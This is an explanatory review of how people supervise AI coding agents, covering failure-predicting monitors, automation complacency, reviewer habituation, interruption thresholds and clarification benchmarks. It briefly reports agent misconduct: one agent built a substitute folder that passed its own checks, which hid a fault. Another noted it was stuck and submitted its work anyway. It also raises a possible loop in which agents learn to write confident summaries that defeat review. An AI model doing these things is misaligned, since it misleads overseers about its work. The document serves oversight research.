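Timing could explain much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the median run had one edit in 39 steps for Qwen3.6 and two in 55 for Laguna, so many agents have probably changed nothing in the first ten turns. Until the first edit, every run of a task has exactly the same code, and even a perfect reading of that code wouldn't show which run will succeed.

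Task difficulty could explain the rest. Silva and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different tasks, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. Code for hard tasks fails more often, so such a probe would score well across tasks without detecting the state of the code.

Filling the empty cell would show which explanation matters more. Researchers could take the existing probe for correct code and compare only runs of the same task by the same model, each right after its first edit. That would remove differences in task difficulty and the obvious difference between edited and unedited code. They could then repeat the comparison after each later edit. After the last edit, the current code is the final code, so the two kinds of probe would be predicting the same thing.

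If the within-task AUROC stayed near 0.8, the probes would be detecting the state of the code, and early prediction would have failed only because the outcome wasn't visible yet. A supervisor could then use such a probe when the agent announces that it has finished. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5, the published scores would mostly reflect task difficulty. The result should also beat 0.66, the within-task AUROC that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got on this collection from the agents' visible behavior over complete runs.

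### When the response is to ask a person

The threshold of 0.84 to 0.93 applies to stopping runs to save tokens. It need not apply to asking a person to check a run, because the run can continue if the person finds nothing wrong, whereas stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the work.

A person can also correct an agent without discarding its work, as a restart from scratch would. The programmer who tells the website agent the right directory keeps the pages it has already written. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a restart system in which restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while passing the earlier edits to the new attempt raised it to 71.8%.

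Suppose a run will fail with probability $q$, a person who looks can rescue a failing run with probability $r$, a rescue saves $V$ minutes and looking takes $c$ minutes. Looking is worthwhile on average if

$$q\,r\,V > c$$

Suppose 30% of runs fail, a person can rescue half of those, each rescue saves two hours, and checking a run takes five minutes. Each check then saves an expected $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 120 = 18$ minutes. With these invented numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is above about 8%, so the supervisor should check every run even without a monitor. However, a check may use up much more than five minutes, since the interruption also disrupts whatever else the person was doing.

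A monitor becomes useful when there are too many runs to check, and even a score that ignores what happens during the runs can then help. Suppose a supervisor has time to check ten of the 20 Django runs. Using the score based on failure rates, they would check the ten runs of the harder task and find nine of the ten failures. Picking runs at random, they would find five on average. A person may also be able to contribute most on hard tasks. Shi and Assunção point out that a retry can fix a bad attempt but not a task beyond the model's ability. For such tasks, they suggest stopping or asking a human.

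A difficulty score is fixed before the run begins, so a supervisor can't use it to decide when to look. A monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.5 doesn't help either, because it is as likely to raise the alarm in an attempt that will succeed as in an attempt at the same task that will fail. With such a monitor, a supervisor could catch problems during a run just as well by checking at fixed points, such as after the agent's first edit or before it does anything irreversible.

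## Why supervisors miss the failures of systems they trust

Checking an agent's run at fixed points works only if the supervisor does the checks and can recognize a fault. Psychologists studied both problems in pilots and industrial plant operators long before coding agents existed. They found that people who oversee a mostly reliable system often check it too little and can struggle to take over when it fails.

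### Complacency and similar problems

Automation complacency, or checking a trusted system too little, is easy to confuse with three other problems that can have the same result. Suppose a programmer supervised the agent that built a website in the wrong directory, and missed the mistake:

| Problem | How the programmer misses it |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Expects the run to go well and never looks at the directory |
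| Automation bias | Sees a file listing that looks wrong, but accepts the agent's message that it is in the repository |
| Loss of vigilance | Tries to follow every step, but stops taking them in after a while |
| Loss of skill | Studies the file listing, but no longer knows what the repository should contain |

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. Doing nothing can look just like complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

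The remedies differ, though. A reminder might get the complacent programmer to look at the directory, but it wouldn't help the one who no longer knows the repository.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the monitor missed. For some participants, the monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

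After about 20 minutes, participants whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose monitor had changing reliability. But when people only had to watch the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the monitor's reliability changed.

So people could spot the failures, but they missed them because of how they divided their attention. Boredom is a poor explanation, because watching the systems should have been more boring with no other tasks to do.

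A programmer who supervises an agent while writing other code, or supervises several agents at once, also has to divide their attention. An agent that performs unevenly might keep the programmer more alert than one that performs steadily. If so, the most worrying agents are those that work well for weeks before a serious failure, as Summer Yue's email agent did in her test inbox.

### Experience and the degree of automation

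Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also report that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A company that tells its programmers to check everything, or adds a second reviewer, may therefore gain less than it expects.

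The amount of work that the system takes over also matters. Researchers call this the degree of automation. An assistant that points out a suspicious function has a lower degree than an agent that decides how to fix the function and then edits it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees. They named the pattern after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed:

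| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when the person has to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the person | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will probably happen next. The correlations compare rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that performance rose with every increase in automation. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomous systems even lists extra mental work among the drawbacks of automation, because people have to deal with a more complex system.

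The damage was greatest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two experiments, but it is relevant to coding agents, which choose nearly all of their own actions.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the pattern with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They found no support for it, and on their measure, situation awareness improved with more automation.

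Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant broke while the automated system guiding the operators kept working, so it is no surprise that more guidance helped. They also object that the study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The study had only eight crews per condition, and the operators reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open. When a coding agent misunderstands its task, the automation itself has failed, as in the laboratory studies. But a professional programmer has more in common with the plant operators than with students doing an unfamiliar task.

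### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can leave people with a job that nobody could do well, however hard they tried. The argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires practical skill, and skills decline without use. An operator who has spent months watching may handle the process like a beginner, at a moment when it needs an expert.
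3. Dealing with an unfamiliar fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they seldom need it.
4. A good decision also depends on the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.
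5. Nobody can keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.
6. The owners installed the automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, or faster ones. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

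Bainbridge concluded that only a person who has been controlling the process all along could do the work that automation requires of the operator. Operators become less able to do this work as the system improves, because they get less practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Some of this fits coding agents poorly. Bainbridge accepted that a process can simply be shut down if stopping it causes little loss, and a programmer can usually pause an agent, spend an hour reading the code and undo the changes. Tests can also check many of the agent's decisions, even ones the programmer couldn't have made. The premises about knowledge and current state seem to apply better, since a programmer with an hour to read the code still has to understand it.

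Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, and advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent can also hide a fault like this. In the run where one wrongly concluded that it couldn't create a shared folder, it built a substitute elsewhere, and all its checks on the substitute passed. An old method of keeping operators attentive is to make them write down readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A programmer can probably approve a series of commands in the same way.

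### People who no longer follow the process

Some people react slowly to a failure even when they aren't complacent, because they watch dutifully but don't understand the situation well enough to act. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this out-of-the-loop problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. In their study, an expert system (a program that makes decisions in a specialized field) helped people with an automated navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

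Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route compares the options and remembers why they rejected some, but someone watching a program choose can see the same options without comparing them. Similarly, a programmer might read every line an agent changes and still not know why it avoided a simpler fix, which they could need to know when the agent's fix breaks.

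Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what is going on, and less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Better agents would then fail less often but leave supervisors less prepared for the failures that remain. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much rarer the failures become and how much worse people handle them.

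### When checking less is the right decision

A person who checks a reliable system less often may be acting sensibly. In the earlier example, five-minute checks could rescue half of the failing runs, saving two hours per rescue. Because 30% of runs failed, each check saved 18 minutes on average. If a better agent fails in only 5% of runs, a check saves three minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes.

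A missed failure doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent, because someone who stops checking for good reason will also miss some failures. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that when people rely on a faulty system, the cause may be how they make decisions under uncertainty, although complacency often seems the natural explanation. How someone uses a computer's help can depend on the particular case, the person's skill and the design of the system.

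To call a supervisor complacent, a researcher needs to know how much the supervisor should have checked. That depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much effort checking takes, all of which are easy to set in a laboratory and hard to estimate in a company. The researcher also has to measure how much the supervisor did check, for example from eye movements or a record of opened files, because if two supervisors check equally often and only one misses a fault, that one may have been unlucky.

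Comparing how often a supervisor checks high-stakes and low-stakes work also helps to identify complacency. If a failure in the payment system would waste 20 hours, checking an agent that fails 5% of the time saves an expected $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 1200 = 30$ minutes. A supervisor who skips checks on minor scripts but still checks the payment code is probably weighing the time a check takes against the time it saves, while one who has stopped checking both is probably complacent.

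The flight-simulator experiment is some evidence against the rational explanation. Everyone had to take attention away from steering to check the monitor, so that can't explain why people whose monitor had constant reliability did worse than those whose monitor's reliability changed. Some people in the constant group also had a monitor that always worked poorly, which gave them good reason to check it. However, changing reliability is also a reason to keep checking, because people can't otherwise find out how well the monitor is working now. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have been reasonable.

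### What reviewers of agent code do

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request. This is a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

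This could be complacency, but the paper acknowledges that it could also be a rational adjustment. All four agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. An invented example with 100 pull requests shows why approval rates can't settle the question (it assumes that reviewers reject only faulty changes):

| Situation | Faulty changes | Faults caught | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
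|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 15 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Later, if the reviewer checks less | 30 | 10 | 90 | 20 |

Approvals rise by ten points either way. To tell the two apart, one would have to count the faults that got through.

A comparison group can also help, and Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used one. Awan tracked 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, using 11 measures of their work, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. If $\Delta$ is the average change in a measure from before to after, the estimated effect of adopting agents is

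$$\text{effect} = \Delta_{\text{agents}} - \Delta_{\text{no agents}}$$

Suppose approvals rise from 70% to 80% in repositories with agents and from 68% to 78% in the others. Both rose by ten points, so the estimated effect is zero.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but reviews in the control repositories changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents put about as much effort into coding as before and did slightly better on all three measures of testing. Their pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer, the only large effect that Awan attributes to agents. Awan interprets the longer descriptions as more documentation, though agents may have written some of the text.

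The result is good evidence against the claim that adopting an agent makes a developer careless, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on reviews. Developers in the control repositories may have used AI tools that left no visible trace, or rushed their reviews because AI had increased the amount of code everywhere. In either case, the comparison would have subtracted part of AI's effect along with the general trend. The speed, detail and permissiveness of reviews also don't show how many faults reviewers missed.

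Both studies use the same collection of GitHub data, yet *Habituation at the Gate* attributes the rise in approvals to reviewers' experience rather than the passage of time. The two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes. The studies may also be measuring different things, since *Habituation at the Gate* looks only at reviews of agents' work. Awan's study has a control group, so it is better evidence of whether agents caused the change.

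Other evidence suggests that developers remain wary. *AIDev* (2026), the paper that describes the GitHub data, cites eye-tracking experiments in which developers searched and validated more when they knew code came from an AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports that professional engineers' work shifted modestly towards verification, and it cites a 2025 survey in which more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it. But people can distrust a tool and still check it too little if they have too much to review. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* found this problem only when people had other tasks, and agents tend to increase the number of changes waiting for review.

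### Whether oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the field. These abilities decline as people use agents, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or solve problems themselves. The supervisor is usually also the agent's user, and has to assess each request for approval while trying to get their own work done.

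Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval, a step that the plants Bainbridge described didn't have. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training could teach agents to write confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but present no measurements of it.

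This is a position paper, and the evidence it cites is uneven. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which shows little about whether a programmer can still spot a bug. Work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents is more relevant. These developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with the agents whose tests were based on their own misreadings of a specification.

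Awan's study appeared two months after the position paper and found no decline in effort that it could attribute to agents. That counts against the idea that people who work with agents quickly stop trying. It doesn't test the central claim, which is about whether people can still judge the work, because someone can write more tests than before while understanding the code less.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and following a plan with many steps as it unfolds is much more demanding. They also doubt that better explanations are enough, since people need the same weakened abilities to evaluate an explanation. That seems too pessimistic about some tools, such as a command that prints the current directory, which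 requires very little judgement.

Their proposals include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating supervisors and scheduling regular work without AI. They also suggest monitoring supervisors for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but an improving agent could produce that pattern too. Planting known errors in the agent's output, which they also propose, is a better test. In the invented example with 100 pull requests, a reviewer who had become careless would catch a third of the planted errors, while one who had only adjusted to a better agent would still catch two-thirds.

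Bainbridge warned, however, that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, as planted errors do. Mitchell and colleagues themselves point out that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also recommend training supervisors to evaluate AI output, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training can't prevent automation bias, which is a reason not to rely on training.

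### When the supervisor's understanding fades too

The operators Bainbridge described oversaw plants whose design stayed mostly the same. An operator who had lost track needed to find out the current temperatures and pressures, but not where the pipes were. A coding agent changes the design of the system its supervisor oversees. After forty edits, the codebase no longer matches the supervisor's memory of it, which can become stale just as an agent's observation of a file can.

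A supervisor is useful partly because they can be right when the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent's understanding of the code is wrong 20% of the time, and so is the supervisor's. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If they are always wrong at the same time, both are wrong 20% of the time, and the supervisor adds no protection.

An agent and its supervisor are likely to misunderstand the work at the same time, because long sessions with many changes are hard for both. The supervisor also learns much of what they know about the work from the agent's messages. If the agent has misread a file, a supervisor who relies on its closing message will share the mistake.

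An agent and its supervisor lose track of different things, though. An agent can reread a file in seconds, while a person may need an hour to understand it again. But the supervisor is more likely to remember what they wanted, as Yue remembered what she had told her email agent. Supervisors may therefore stay good at catching forgotten instructions for longer than at catching errors in the code.

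Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the supervisor's knowledge of the code fades. With a 30% failure rate, a check saved 18 minutes because the supervisor could rescue half of the failing runs. If the supervisor no longer knows the code and can rescue only a tenth, the same check saves $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 120 = 3.6$ minutes but takes five. Skipping it is now rational, even though the agent is no more reliable. A supervisor who skips checks then learns even less about the code. Reminders to be careful wouldn't help much, because the supervisor isn't being careless.

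It is less certain how quickly programmers lose track of code that an agent writes for them. Mitchell and colleagues quote a description of developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study in which regular users of code-suggesting AI assistants tried a coding agent that writes files and runs code on its own. The agent reduced users' effort and helped with tasks they might not have completed themselves, but making sure they adequately understood what it was doing remained a challenge.

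*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, which found no maintainability penalty when developers extended code others had written with AI assistance. This suggests such code isn't unusually hard to learn. However, those developers had to work on the code themselves, which is a good way to learn it. A supervisor who only approves an agent's changes may never do that.

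Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest regular work without AI. A programmer could occasionally fix a bug by hand in the part of the code where the agent has been most active. Neither paper tests whether this preserves enough understanding to catch an agent's mistakes. Manual work would also take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

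## When an agent should stop and ask

Supervisors who can't follow everything an agent does depend on the agent, or on a monitor watching it, to call them at the right moments. Each call interrupts their other work, so an agent that calls constantly saves them little time. If it never calls, they have to find its mistakes themselves.

### The interruption threshold

Suppose a run is in trouble with probability $p$. A needless interruption costs the supervisor $c$ minutes, and a justified one saves $s$ minutes after the cost of the interruption itself. Interrupting is worthwhile on average if

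$$p\,s > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+s}$$

If $c$ is 5 minutes and $s$ is 60, the threshold is 5/65, or about 8%, so the agent should interrupt even when the run is very probably fine. If the supervisor is deep in other work and an interruption loses them 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 25%. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signals such as how long the programmer has been idle, how quickly they are editing and what is in their calendar.

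The formula takes for granted that the supervisor can help. *Value of Information* (2026) starts instead from the answers that the user might give to a question $q$:

$$\text{NetVoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[V(b^{q,y})\big] - V(b) - c$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $b^{q,y}$ is its belief after hearing answer $y$, and $V$ is the value of the best action given a belief. The agent should ask only if the result is positive. If it would do the same thing whatever the user said, the first two terms are equal and the result is negative. The stakes also vary from one question to the next, so a fixed threshold on probability alone isn't always optimal, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. People may weigh questions in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do with full information.

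Using the threshold also requires an accurate probability, which agents rarely provide. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro reported an average risk of about 1% before runs that failed 78% of the time, well below a threshold of 8%. If an interruption would save an hour in each failing run and waste five minutes in each of the others, asking every time would have saved $0.78 \times 60 - 0.22 \times 5 \approx 46$ minutes per run on average.

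An agent that overestimates risk wastes time by asking unnecessary questions. If it reports a 20% risk when the true risk is 2%, each interruption loses 3.7 minutes on average. Rescaling the reported risks against past runs corrects both overestimates and underestimates, but if the agent reports nearly the same risk for every run, it will then either always ask or never ask.

### Why most alarms can be false

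Imagine a monitor that catches 60% of failing runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. How far a supervisor can trust its alarms depends on how often runs fail. This is what happens in 1,000 runs:

| | 20% of runs fail | 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 120 | 12 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Failures without an alarm | 80 | 8 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | **60%** | **11%** |

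The monitor distinguishes the two kinds of run equally well in both columns, but when failures are rare, it has far more good runs to flag by mistake. So as agents improve, a larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false unless the monitor improves too.

An alarm that is right only 11% of the time can still be worth having. Using the estimates above, the supervisor saves 12 × 60 minutes on the correct alarms and loses 98 × 5 on the false ones, a net gain of 230 minutes. If each false alarm takes ten minutes, the break-even threshold rises to 14% and the supervisor loses 260 minutes overall. People also often take alarms less seriously after many false ones, and this calculation doesn't include that effect.

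This hypothetical monitor is much better than the real monitors built to predict failure early in a run. When compared on runs of the same task, those barely beat chance. If a monitor flags runs at random, the share of its alarms that are correct is only the share of runs that fail.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A monitor that predicts failure well can still do harm, depending on what happens after the alarm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model, which they call a critic, to predict from a run in progress whether it would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. These are the success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several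 facts:

| Agent's model | No critic | Undo and retry | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |

To explain this, the researchers count the runs that an intervention rescues and the runs that it ruins. If a share $p$ of runs would fail anyway, the intervention rescues a share $r$ of those and ruins a share $d$ of the others, then

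$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. This is the interruption threshold again, with costs and savings counted in runs instead of minutes. In a trial on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so interventions would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did. In the full test, warnings raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

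The critic's skill seems to have made little difference. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time with the critic and 49% when the harness intervened equally often at random steps. The harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. After an undo, agents often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. Even intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by just 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points.

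The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate the critic's usefulness. The test data came from just 21 tasks, so the critic may have scored well partly by recognizing hard tasks, which doesn't help it choose when to intervene.

These results are discouraging for automatic warnings, but less so for asking a person, because a person can tell the agent what is wrong and neither intervention did. Vasudev and colleagues did not test human help, and none of their three benchmarks is about software development.

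### Doubts about the request and doubts about the work

Before it asks, an agent needs to know what kind of doubt it has. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same user. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Only the user can answer these questions, unless somebody has already written down the answers. By contrast, an agent that is unsure whether a function handles an empty list can find out by running it.

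A single confidence number mixes uncertainty about the user's request with uncertainty about the agent's action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report them separately. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and explained the rating. If the rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification. Otherwise it acted and then stated its confidence that the action would help. Its ratings and explanations stayed in its context for later steps.

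Matsnev compared this with two simpler methods, in which the agent stated one confidence number and decided for itself whether to ask. In one of them, the number stayed in the agent's context. Five models did household and shopping tasks, half of which lacked a detail, such as the color of a shirt or where to put a mug. An agent that asked about an incomplete task then received the full request. These are averages over the five models, with a row added for an agent that always asks:

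| Method | Household F1 | Household accuracy | Shopping F1 | Shopping accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| One number, kept in context | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Two numbers, kept in context | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Asking about every task | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separating the two doubts scored clearly higher on F1 than the other methods. But F1 ignores tasks where the agent rightly didn't ask, so an agent that always asks can still score well. Accuracy counts those tasks too, and on accuracy the new method was useful for the household tasks but no better than chance for the shopping ones, except with GLM-4.7, which reached 72% on shopping.

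The confidence estimates were poorly calibrated. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every benchmark, and its expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

Reporting more uncertainty may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Matsnev calls this capability dilution and suggests that the reports use up reasoning the agent needs for the task. The evidence is mixed, though:

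| Success rate | One number | One number, kept | Two numbers, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and benchmarks | 28.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1, simulated websites | 32.1% | 30.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.1, standard shopping tasks | 31.9% | 41.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1, standard household tasks | 57.5% | 68.5% | 58.9% |

The average falls steadily, but only by 0.8 points at each step, which could be chance. GPT-5.1 did best with the middle method on two of the three benchmarks. Its large drop on the websites is the strongest sign of a real loss in performance.

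Matsnev also tested whether the confidence numbers were needed to predict failure. Multiplying the confidences of all the steps in a run gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1 on the standard household tasks. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and the product mostly reflected length. On the shopping tasks, the real confidences beat both substitutes by a few hundredths. A developer who wants an agent to ask questions when its confidence is low should first check that confidence predicts failure better than the number of steps does.

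### Whether coding agents ask

Coding agents have become much better at asking for missing information, but they are still worse at it than at coding. When *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, models struggled to tell incomplete reports from complete ones.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question was about one of these gaps. On the programming tasks, models solved these shares in at least one of three attempts:

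| Model | With all the facts | When it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, and submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do far better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, which covers both kinds of task, with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but scored about 24% in the original paper, so part of the apparent progress probably comes from changes in the test. But the rise from 38.3% for Opus 4.6 to 77.3% for Fable 5.2 on the same leaderboard is still large. Asking also lags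 far behind coding in Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests long software tasks, and 57.0% in HiL-Bench. The two benchmarks use different harnesses, and half of HiL-Bench is database work, so the comparison is rough.

Training can improve how a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. By the threshold formula, a question is worth asking under these rewards if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. The model also got a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

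Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested larger projects, based on 100 freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could look through the materials and question a simulated client for as long as it liked, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering software that passed every test in 67% of the projects. For two weaker models, the researchers measured how much the questions helped:

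| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, agents recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by missing requirements. Some of the remaining loss came from misunderstanding. After the client had fully explained a requirement, agents still described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases.

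The researchers found these misunderstandings by questioning each agent about the requirements in a separate session. Across the nine models, an agent's code met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent explained that requirement correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when its explanation was wrong. A supervisor could likewise ask the agent to restate the important requirements before it starts, and correct any mistakes.

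Every task in HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar is missing information, so the benchmarks can't show whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a request is complete. This matters a great deal if most requests are complete.

### When an answer comes too late

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from tasks and supplying it at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. These are the shares of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts:

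| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The groups were small, but learning the goal early gave a large advantage. Late answers helped more on programming tasks where the missing information was a constraint, such as a rule the code had to follow, rather than a goal. Agents solved 81% of these tasks if they learned the constraint after 10% of the run, 68% if they learned it after 90%, and 56% if they never did.

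The interruption threshold should therefore rise during a run. If a share $C$ of the work already depends on the missing fact, a question can save at most $s(1-C)$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{c + s(1-C)}$$

With the usual 5 and 60 minutes, it is 8% at the start and 45% when 90% of the work depends on the fact.

In practice, agents ask about goals too late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues let three models, all now about a year old, decide whether and when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

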